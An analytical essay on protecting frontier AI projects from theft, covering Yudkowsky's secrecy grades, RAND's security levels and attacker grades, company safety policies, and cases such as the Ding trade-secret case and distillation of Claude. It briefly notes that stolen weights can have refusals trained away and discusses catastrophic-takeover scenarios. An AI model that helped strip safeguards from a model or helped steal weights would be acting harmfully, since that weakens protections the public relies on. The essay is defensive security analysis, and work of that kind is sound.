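| Token | Members accept that some colleagues want to keep code and ideas secret; a researcher can get away with not publishing, at some personal cost | Strangers cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | Some members understand why secrecy matters and work in a closed group, with the leaders' approval | A member's little brother could not steal the work; the project encrypts it, and the closed group signs non-disclosure agreements |
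| Adequate | Everyone understands and agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know | Major governments could not steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort; everyone passes screening like that for a government security clearance; the code runs in a guarded room with no outside network connection |
| Excellent | No grade given | Protection of military or national-security quality |

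Yudkowsky cared mainly about whether a project was adequate. Even under his adequate grade for opsec, a major government could still steal from a project if it made an exceptional effort. The top level of RAND's later scale is meant to withstand that kind of attack. It also matters that the thief could not go unnoticed, because a project that is unaware of a theft can't warn others or change its plans in response, and will go on relying on a lead it has lost.

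He doubted that a project should try for the excellent grade. Only a body with military force can provide military protection, and guards strong enough to keep out a foreign state could also take over the laboratory. He did not see how a project could accept such protection and still have trustworthy people in command.

He also saw a danger in a project's governing board. In an adequate project, the board would not object to the technical leaders having a way to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to release the AI as open source. This would protect the secret from the board, but it would also let the technical leaders, or anyone who gained control of the mechanism, destroy the project.

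Yudkowsky noted that when two projects merge, the combined project gets the weaker one's grade. If one screens its staff thoroughly and the other only asks for non-disclosure agreements, the combined project includes unscreened staff. A reader of the published version pointed out that researchers might also resign and use what they had learned at a competitor or at their own company. Telling people only what they need to know limits how much each person can take with them, but the most useful researchers usually need to know a lot.

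A company that sells access to its model over the internet cannot meet the adequate standard for that model, because the model has to run on connected machines. Yudkowsky was thinking of a project that would keep its AGI to itself and use it for one purpose.

### Why a leak would be catastrophic

That purpose was to stop anyone else from destroying the world with an AGI. Yudkowsky wanted the project to build the least powerful AGI that could do this. But he expected that for at least a year the project would not be able to trust its AGI with the task. During that period, anyone who had the code could remove the safeguards, favour power over transparency and run it at full speed, which he thought would destroy the world at once. He considered disaster certain if the code leaked to the public during this time, and extremely likely if it leaked to several spy agencies or commercial espionage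 groups.

How much secrecy can achieve depends on how long the project's AGI is dangerous before it is safe to use. Suppose the project needs one year to make its AGI safe, and its nearest rival is two years behind. Without a leak, the project finishes a year before the rival catches up. If a stolen copy lets the rival catch up in three months, the rival has a dangerous AGI nine months before the project has a safe one. But if the safety work takes three years, the rival will have a dangerous AGI before the project has a safe one even without stealing anything, so secrecy alone is not enough. If the AGI is safe to use almost as soon as it is dangerous, the project needs strict secrecy only for a short time.

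Yudkowsky's argument also requires that the thief be able to turn the cautious system into a much more powerful one. This is partly realistic, since anyone who holds the weights of a present-day model can cheaply train away its refusals. But doing so gives access to abilities the model already has, and the argument requires the copy to gain new ones. If the builders had deliberately held the system back, a thief might release a lot of extra power by removing the restraints. If the system was already near the limit of what its design and the available computers allowed, the thief would have roughly what the builders had. That could still do great harm, though probably not within hours.

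Yudkowsky also assumed that an unrestrained AGI would destroy the world. He wrote of the world being "turned into paperclips", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI with a trivial goal uses up everything on Earth to pursue it. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel had already objected, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, that the Institute went far beyond saying that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had seen no clear logical argument for the stronger claim. He said that anyone who wanted one basically had to construct it. If the stronger claim is false, a leak does limited harm, which one can weigh against the benefits of sharing. The harm might still be great, because a project that has lost its lead has less time for safety work.

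The number of thieves matters because only one of them has to be reckless. If five agencies obtained the code, and each had a one-in-five chance of using it recklessly, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. After a public leak, with thousands of copies, even a tiny chance for each holder would make it nearly certain that someone would use the code recklessly. Yudkowsky thought fear would increase the danger, since each state would suspect the others of going ahead. A single thief as careful as the original project would not create this danger, but nobody could count on the code reaching only that thief.

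Finally, the argument requires that the careful holders be unable to stop the reckless one. Yudkowsky expected the first safe AGI to be far weaker than a true superintelligence, unable to defend against one, and barely under its operators' control. This assumption seems right if the reckless copy improves very quickly. If it improves over months or years, other groups with similar systems would have time to notice and respond, and the world might be safer with several capable defenders than with one.

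Yudkowsky feared leaked ideas as well as leaked code. He guessed that someone with a careful project's main insights and lessons could build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour that project had used. An air-gapped server room does little to prevent this, because people carry such lessons in their heads, so he treated closure as separate from opsec.

### The case for openness

Researchers asked to keep an idea secret can reply that somebody else will probably publish a similar one six months later, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in his description of the token grade. This weakens the case for keeping any particular secret but doesn't refute it, since six months is half of the year he thought a project would need. A project that keeps finding new ideas can stay six months ahead, but it can't build up a two-year lead if each secret lasts only six months.

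Openness can also improve the work, because outsiders find faults that the developers have missed. This is one reason Yudkowsky chose an open-source design in 1999. If a system might endanger everyone, the public has reason to want experts it trusts to inspect the design. Developers who share their results also have less reason to suspect each other of secret advances, so openness may calm a race that secrecy would make worse.

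But publishing a design helps careless developers as much as careful ones. It also helps rivals catch up with the leading developer, which will find it hard to stop for six months of tests if they are only a month behind. Yudkowsky blamed Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, for undermining an attempt by Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind to build up a long lead. He said Musk had "started an openness fad and an arms race". A new competitor would have shortened DeepMind's lead even if it had published nothing, so Yudkowsky's account does not show how much damage the openness did.

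Keeping an AGI project closed also gives a few people enormous power, an objection that Yudkowsky's own reasoning supports. If his plan worked, whoever commanded the first AGI could veto any later use of such systems, and he thought a bad commander could permanently ruin the future. He therefore insisted on trustworthy command, which he could describe but had not found in any project. Outsiders also cannot easily judge the commanders of an organisation that keeps its work secret. Publishing the AGI would prevent one group from monopolising it but would also give it to every reckless group.

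Developers can avoid part of this dilemma by sharing only some information. Publishing who controls a project, what its goals are and how its systems are tested reveals much less than publishing the code. MIRI itself planned in 2017 to share with the leading developers what it learned about making AI safe. But developers cannot always separate such knowledge from knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. A method that shows researchers why a model fails at a task may help them control the model, and may also show them how to make it succeed.

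## Security levels against theft, from 2024

Yudkowsky's 2017 grades were his own judgement, each described in a few sentences. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, explained in far more detail how a developer could protect a single asset, the model's weights, from theft. By 2024 several developers had promised stronger security for more dangerous models without saying concretely what it would consist of. RAND wanted companies and governments to share a scale, so that a promise of strong protection would mean roughly the same thing whoever made it.

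### Five grades of attacker

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four more had previously worked at such companies. Six came from the security industry, six were information security specialists from government, and two were experts on insider threats. The team combined the interviews with published accounts of real attacks.

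It sorted attacks into five grades, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind them.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
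| OC4 | Leading intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Insiders are in OC3 even though they may have no budget, because RAND judged that stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a syndicate. The budgets also understate what a state can do, because an agency that built its tools years ago pays only the small extra cost of using them again.

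### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The team then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. It included a method if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing login details, defeating the system that controls access, and finding a way around it. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, including imitating a model by studying its answers. The other four are eavesdropping together with access to isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. A developer that defends well against one category can still lose its weights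 through another.

Experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needed other methods to finish the job. The experts also considered whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk.

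A low score for one operation can still mean a high overall risk. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

The scores determined the security level of most protective measures. If a vector scored above 1 for OC3 but not for OC2, its countermeasures belonged in the third level. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has worried only about criminals may have no defence against these eight vectors.

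The scores are rough, because most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors and the team looked for the centre of their opinions instead of calculating an average. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spying, physical entry, suppliers and what states can do, so the evidence for the upper levels is weaker than for the lower ones. The scores probably underestimate the danger, since many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

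### From SL1 to SL5

RAND defined each security level by the attacker it should withstand, so SL1 corresponds to OC1 and SL5 to OC5. It then drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures it estimated the level would require. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below.

At SL1, a developer can probably stop amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random. It keeps sensitive data inside the company, uses a cloud provider's data centres, restricts and records access, and requires more than a password to log in. RAND advises developers at this level to buy standard security products, because products they build themselves are more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than to fix them.

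SL2 should stop most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target or making a moderate effort. The developer keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, and monitors copies of them across its network. It encrypts the weights whenever it moves them, brings in outsiders to review its security, and always has qualified staff available. Much of this is good practice for any technology company, and the hard part is leaving no gaps. The benchmark does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks to a developer at this level.

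SL3 also covers insiders, criminal syndicates, industrial spies and well-funded terrorist groups. RAND assumes such attackers already have some unexpected access or knowledge. Even authorised staff can therefore reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need several people's approval. The developer runs a programme to detect insiders, checks its suppliers, and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, giving that team access to the design and code. It also needs two independent layers of security, so a thief who defeats one still faces the other.

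At SL4, the developer should be able to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 of these a year. Unlike at lower levels, RAND doesn't trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Special equipment limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and "confidential computing" keeps the weights protected even while a chip is using them. The developer bans personal devices near those machines, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and vets its investors. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

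RAND is more guarded about SL5, asking only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and hardware and software come only from the developer or extremely reliable suppliers. The weights have eight independent security layers, and their protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. Staff would have to leave a critical fault unfixed if fixing it required connecting an outside device.

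In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Its list of measures left out any that would need novel research, but much of the equipment on the list did not yet exist. RAND also thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies. SL5 is hardest to achieve for a commercial service, because customers must be able to reach the model. RAND suggested keeping the weights in a device that answers only a narrow range of requests, much as banks keep encryption keys in sealed hardware.

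The experts disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, and the size of the service may explain part of the disagreement. A service that sends its customers a billion words a day sends about 6 gigabytes of text. If its equipment capped outgoing data at that rate, 2 terabytes of weights would take 11 months to get out, even if customers received nothing. A service a hundred times as large would need a limit a hundred times as high, and the same weights could get out in a little over three days. The limit therefore works best for a model that few people use, such as one still in internal testing.

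### Why knowledge is harder to guard than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same method in their later report on algorithmic insights. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely. The team drew on their judgements and earlier work to compile 44 vectors, most of them carried over from the report on weights.

| Category of attack | Vectors against weights (2024) | Vectors against insights (2026) |
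|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Misusing login details | 4 | 3 |
| Defeating access controls | 4 | 2 |
| Getting around access controls | 3 | 2 |
| Weaknesses specific to AI | 5 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and access to isolated networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 4 |
| Approaches to people | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

Eavesdropping, physical access and approaches to people account for 15 of the 38 attack vectors against weights and 25 of the 44 against insights. The shift is large, but the counts depend partly on how finely each team divided the methods, so they don't measure danger.

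A developer can keep model weights on a few servers, count the copies, monitor what leaves them and withdraw an employee's access, but it has no such control over what the employee has learned. Nobody can log when a researcher memorises an idea, and the researcher takes it to the next job. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights by months can't stop someone from explaining an idea in a few sentences over the telephone. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard call or a chat at a party.

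Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is relatively hard to steal, but a trick that is worth more might fit in one line. Outsiders can work out some insights by studying a finished product. Several attack vectors were feasible even for amateurs, mainly because people make mistakes and companies configure systems badly. AI coding assistants with access to all of a company's code add another risk, because they may show employees things they don't have permission to see.

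The five insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five grades of attacker and add to the measures that protect weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing the research so that each person knows only part of it.

- **ISL1** adds little to ordinary security, mostly tools for detecting intruders.
- **ISL2** introduces an informal need-to-know rule, security training, and set procedures for employees who leave.
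- **ISL3** brings formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and a ban on using personal devices for research.
- **ISL4** separates the compartments cryptographically. Staff face limits on foreign travel, must report certain relationships, and may work only from approved places.
- **ISL5** allows nobody to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. It rules out remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site.

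A developer may protect its weights and its insights at different levels, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. That would make sense if the developer expected a well-resourced thief to want the finished model most, but less sense if the likely thief had plenty of chips and engineers and lacked only the method.

### What developers have promised

Most leading developers now have a written policy on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists the security of model weights as an element they share. METR, which evaluates frontier models, also wrote a template for such policies, *Safety Security Framework*, which sets SL3 on RAND's scale as the minimum security goal. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's framework aligns its security with SL2, SL3 and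 SL4 but does not specify the measures for reaching them, because the company expects those measures to change substantially.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry, but that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

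Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself commits to protections at least as strong as "ASL-3", a package of safeguards from its own scale, which is separate from RAND's SL3. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and closer monitoring, but says it cannot guarantee a level of safety on its own. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with such a model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

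Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones may take the lead. This is a better reason to drop the promise to pause than to weaken commitments on security. Good security protects a developer's weights whatever its competitors do. Thieves may instead steal a similar model from a competitor, but if the developer has a clear lead, no competitor has one.

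Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, whose goals are targets, not binding commitments. In October 2026 it reported that it had built a prototype of its main work processes under extreme security. The project focused on running workloads in isolated environments and measuring the loss of productivity, and did not try to bring physical security to the same level. The company planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of wider security improvements by July 2027. The roadmap also says it is plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic recommends SL4 for a threshold that it could therefore reach several months before its main security deadline, and that deadline does not commit the company to reaching SL4.

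### Scores, estimates and what outsiders can check

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. On risk treatment, which includes security against theft alongside other safeguards, the median was 21 per cent.

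In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven expert reviewers graded companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The reviewers criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening or abandoning promises to pause unilaterally.

Neither assessment measures how hard a company's weights are to steal. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments and warn that these may not match practice. A company with a detailed policy would score well even if nobody followed it, and excellent security would not keep a company with a vague policy from scoring badly.

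Estimates of developers' actual security come from people who know the industry. In the talk *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She called this a personal estimate that was "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people who want to make SL5 available to American developers. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at broadly SL3, which would leave them exposed to state attackers. The two estimates are compatible with slow progress over a year, but two informal judgements are not enough to establish it.

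| Statement | Source | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Protections will stay at least as strong as ASL-3 | Anthropic | The wording and the company's own descriptions, but not the controls themselves |
| A strong majority of listed improvements by July 2027 | Anthropic | Whether the company reports success; it has removed some details from the public roadmap |
| Security aligned with SL2 to SL4 | Google DeepMind's framework | The wording only, since it specifies no measures |
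| Policy scores of 8 to 34 per cent | Stelling and colleagues | Almost everything: the policies, the scores and the reasons are public |
| Framework grades from F to B− | Future of Life Institute | The published evidence, but not each reviewer's grades |
| Most developers between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025 | Thiergart | Almost nothing without access to the companies |
| Frontier companies broadly at SL3 in 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Almost nothing without access to the companies |

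Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, because a full account would help a thief. Anthropic therefore removes some passages from the Risk Reports it regularly publishes. Its policy requires an outside review of a report if the removed passages matter to the assessment and the report covers a model able to automate AI research. The reviewer would see almost everything and publish an opinion. Anthropic also plans an outside check, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of how well they worked.

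A company can also be honestly mistaken about its defences. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on one of these reports, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Classifiers guard against misuse rather than theft, but the episode is a reason to have someone other than the developer test the defences.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to consider a measure "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. In their RAND report on governance, Mitch and colleagues outline stronger ways to check compliance. A government could enforce security standards or authorise developers to supply federal agencies, or an industry consortium could certify its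 members.

### Whether anyone can hold out against a state

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any defence could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A model in use has to run on machines that depend on staff and suppliers, and a patient attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If a defence left a state with a 10 per cent chance of success each year, the chance of a theft within five years would be about 41 per cent.

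This shows that security cannot be guaranteed permanently, but RAND never promised that, and delaying a theft is still valuable. Because the cost of training an equally capable model falls so quickly, a thief who succeeds only after two years gains much less. Even the most capable states mount only a handful of OC5 operations, and a developer vulnerable only to these will withstand many lesser attempts. Thiergart similarly expects strong security to at least make attacks far more expensive.

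Delaying a theft protects the project better than it protects the public. An old model that can help design a weapon remains dangerous after it loses its commercial value, unless people have used the delay to prepare defences against the weapon.

### Whether levels measure security or paperwork

A developer can meet every item on a benchmark and still be vulnerable. It can perfectly enforce a policy that overlooks something, or replace a difficult measure with an easier one and call the two equivalent. RAND recognised that a prescriptive list may draw attention away from a company's particular weaknesses, and said that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a system for checking compliance.

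Under RAND's definition, a developer reaches SL3 by being able to stop an OC3 attacker, and the list of benchmarks is only a guide to doing so. The benchmarks include tests. From SL3, an elite team attacks the developer's systems, and at SL4 people and automated tools try to take the weights out. A successful attack shows that the developer's claim to the level was wrong, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the developer is secure, because a state may know methods that the testers don't. Without the levels, each company would decide privately what "secure" meant, including for risks that fall mostly on other people.

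### The cost to research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its costs generally disputed neither the need for it nor the high costs. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret justified those costs. Thiergart, who wants SL5, thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

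A company might hesitate to adopt strict security because it slows research. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and strict security slows its research by 20 per cent, so that it loses about 2.4 months of progress each year. A theft that let the rival catch up completely would erase the 12-month lead, so the security is worthwhile for the developer only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points. With a six-month lead, the reduction would have to be at least 40 points. A developer with a smaller lead therefore gains less by protecting it, although a theft could do just as much harm to everyone else.

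Developers can reduce the conflict between access and security with software that lets researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. They can also reduce the cost of security by reserving the strictest measures for their most dangerous models. Thiergart also suggests that governments reward high security with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, which would give companies a reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits others.

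### Years of preparation

Some parts of the top level take a long time to put in place. Secure buildings need construction and official approval, staff need vetting, and developers have to find suppliers they can trust. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some of this to take years, and advise any organisation that might need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning before it is sure it will. In May 2025 the SL5 Task Force aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart wanted it within one or two years, and thought the effort was already about three years late.

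Work on SL5 can be useful even if highly capable models arrive before it is complete. Early in 2026, Anthropic became sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might appear, but it finished its prototype anyway. A developer that has tested which tasks still work in isolation, and with what drawbacks, can move its most sensitive models onto an isolated network first. Many of the other measures help on their own. Giving fewer people access, keeping fewer copies of the weights and tightening outbound limits all make theft harder at any security level. Secure facilities are among the slowest items to build and protect nothing until they are finished, so a developer that waits for proof that it needs one will have to do without it for years.

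## Thefts and intrusions on the public record, 2023 to 2026

RAND's ratings are estimates of what thieves could do to an AI company. Since 2023, the public has also learned of a handful of cases in which people took something from an AI company, broke into one or are accused of spying on one. The cases involve an unidentified hacker, two engineers, three rival laboratories and a security start-up looking for flaws.

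### A hacker in OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI has not said publicly how long the hacker had access.

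OpenAI's executives told the staff about the intrusion in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders learned of the intrusion about 15 months after the staff did.

Some employees worried that a state could get in the same way. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, saying he had leaked information. He called the dismissal political, but the company said his security warnings had not led to it.

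OpenAI's silence about the breach did its customers no obvious harm, since they had lost nothing. But a forum where researchers compare notes is likely to contain algorithmic insights, which can be worth more to a rival than customer records. Nobody outside the company has been able to check its belief that the hacker acted alone.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents to a personal account in May 2022. The documents described the computing systems Google uses to train and run its AI. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding had moved more than 14,000 files within a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. Google's monitoring didn't detect the copying because he copied out text and diagrams instead of sending the original documents. Help Net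 Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, citing court records, puts the confidential material at more than 2,000 pages.

While still employed by Google, Ding became chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. His theft began to come to light in December 2023, shortly after he spoke publicly at a technology conference in China and about 19 months after the copying began. If he had been more discreet, he might have resigned from Google without anyone noticing the theft.

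In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that a grand jury had charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets (*Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven such counts and seven counts of economic espionage, meaning theft intended to benefit a foreign government (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Judge Vince Chhabria later set aside the espionage convictions. According to Business Today (2026), the judge found that the evidence did not establish that Ding had known or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

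The seven trade-secret convictions stand. Each carried up to ten years in prison, and on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500. A start-up built on such secrets could be worth far more than these payments, so the sentence may not deter many others.

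China's role in the case is still disputed. Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, and prosecutors pointed to documents about copying and upgrading Google's platform to meet China's needs. Chhabria's ruling concerned what Ding knew and intended, so it does not settle whether the Chinese state would have gained from his work. Google lost the same secrets either way, but the difference matters to other developers, who have to judge whether they are facing ambitious employees or government recruits.

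### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without entering its developer's systems. In distillation, engineers train one model on the answers of a stronger one, so that it picks up some of the stronger model's skills. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but anyone who can buy access to a competitor's model can collect its answers and train on them too.

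Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its model Claude on an industrial scale, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories had used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

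| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship | Data attached to the requests, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision | Data attached to the requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
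| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Data attached to the requests, technical traces, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic gave no dates for the other two campaigns, so outsiders cannot tell how long those went unnoticed.

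Such copying is hard to spot partly because it is spread over so many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer might reach through legitimate use. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear only when it looks at many accounts together and finds them sending tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at one skill.

Limits on outgoing data, which can delay the theft of weights by months, are little help here. At 1,000 words each, 16 million answers would come to roughly 100 gigabytes of text, about a twentieth of the size of a two-terabyte set of weights, and sending such text to customers is the purpose of the service. Anthropic has instead built programs to detect suspicious patterns, tightened checks on the kinds of account that the resellers exploited most, and shared technical evidence with other AI companies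 and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

People disagree about whether distillation counts as theft. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic complains that the laboratories used fraudulent accounts, broke its terms of service and evaded its ban on access from China. Those are grounds for closing an account or suing, but none of them depends on the laboratories having copied a secret, and Claude gave every answer to someone it was serving as a customer.

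Anthropic also argued that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on skills taken from American models, and therefore does not show that American limits on chip exports have failed. The company has long supported those limits. It did not measure how much any of the three laboratories' models had improved, and it described the evidence against them without publishing it. It said that other companies saw the same actors on their own services and that this supported some of the attributions. I find the copying easier to believe than the claim that it explains a significant part of the laboratories' progress. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, for example, seem too few to account for much of its progress.

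The campaigns could also harm people outside the project. Anthropic warned that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so governments or criminals could use them to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is plausible, since a model trained on Claude's answers to coding questions learns to code without necessarily learning what Claude refuses to do. But the laboratories can add their own safeguards, and they mostly sought skills that ordinary customers pay for. The copying may also give the public cheaper models.

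### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement. Company leaders used the room to meet government officials and other executives, and to discuss unpublished research and strategy.

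On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to use it. On 5 October, five days after staff found the device, he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left in another room, and prosecutors say it held his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder.

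Alfozan is charged with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept private conversations. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) reports that the trial will begin on 20 January 2027 and that OpenAI found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

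The prosecution and defence disagree most about Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports the prosecution's claim that a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with him and repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors also say he was days away from fleeing when agents arrested him, and that a Saudi military official booked the flight on which his wife and son left the next day. The defence replies that he had bought the family's one-way tickets more than two weeks before anyone installed a recorder. It says the family was going to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, that he had an interview for US citizenship the following month, and that the military official was a relative of his wife by marriage.

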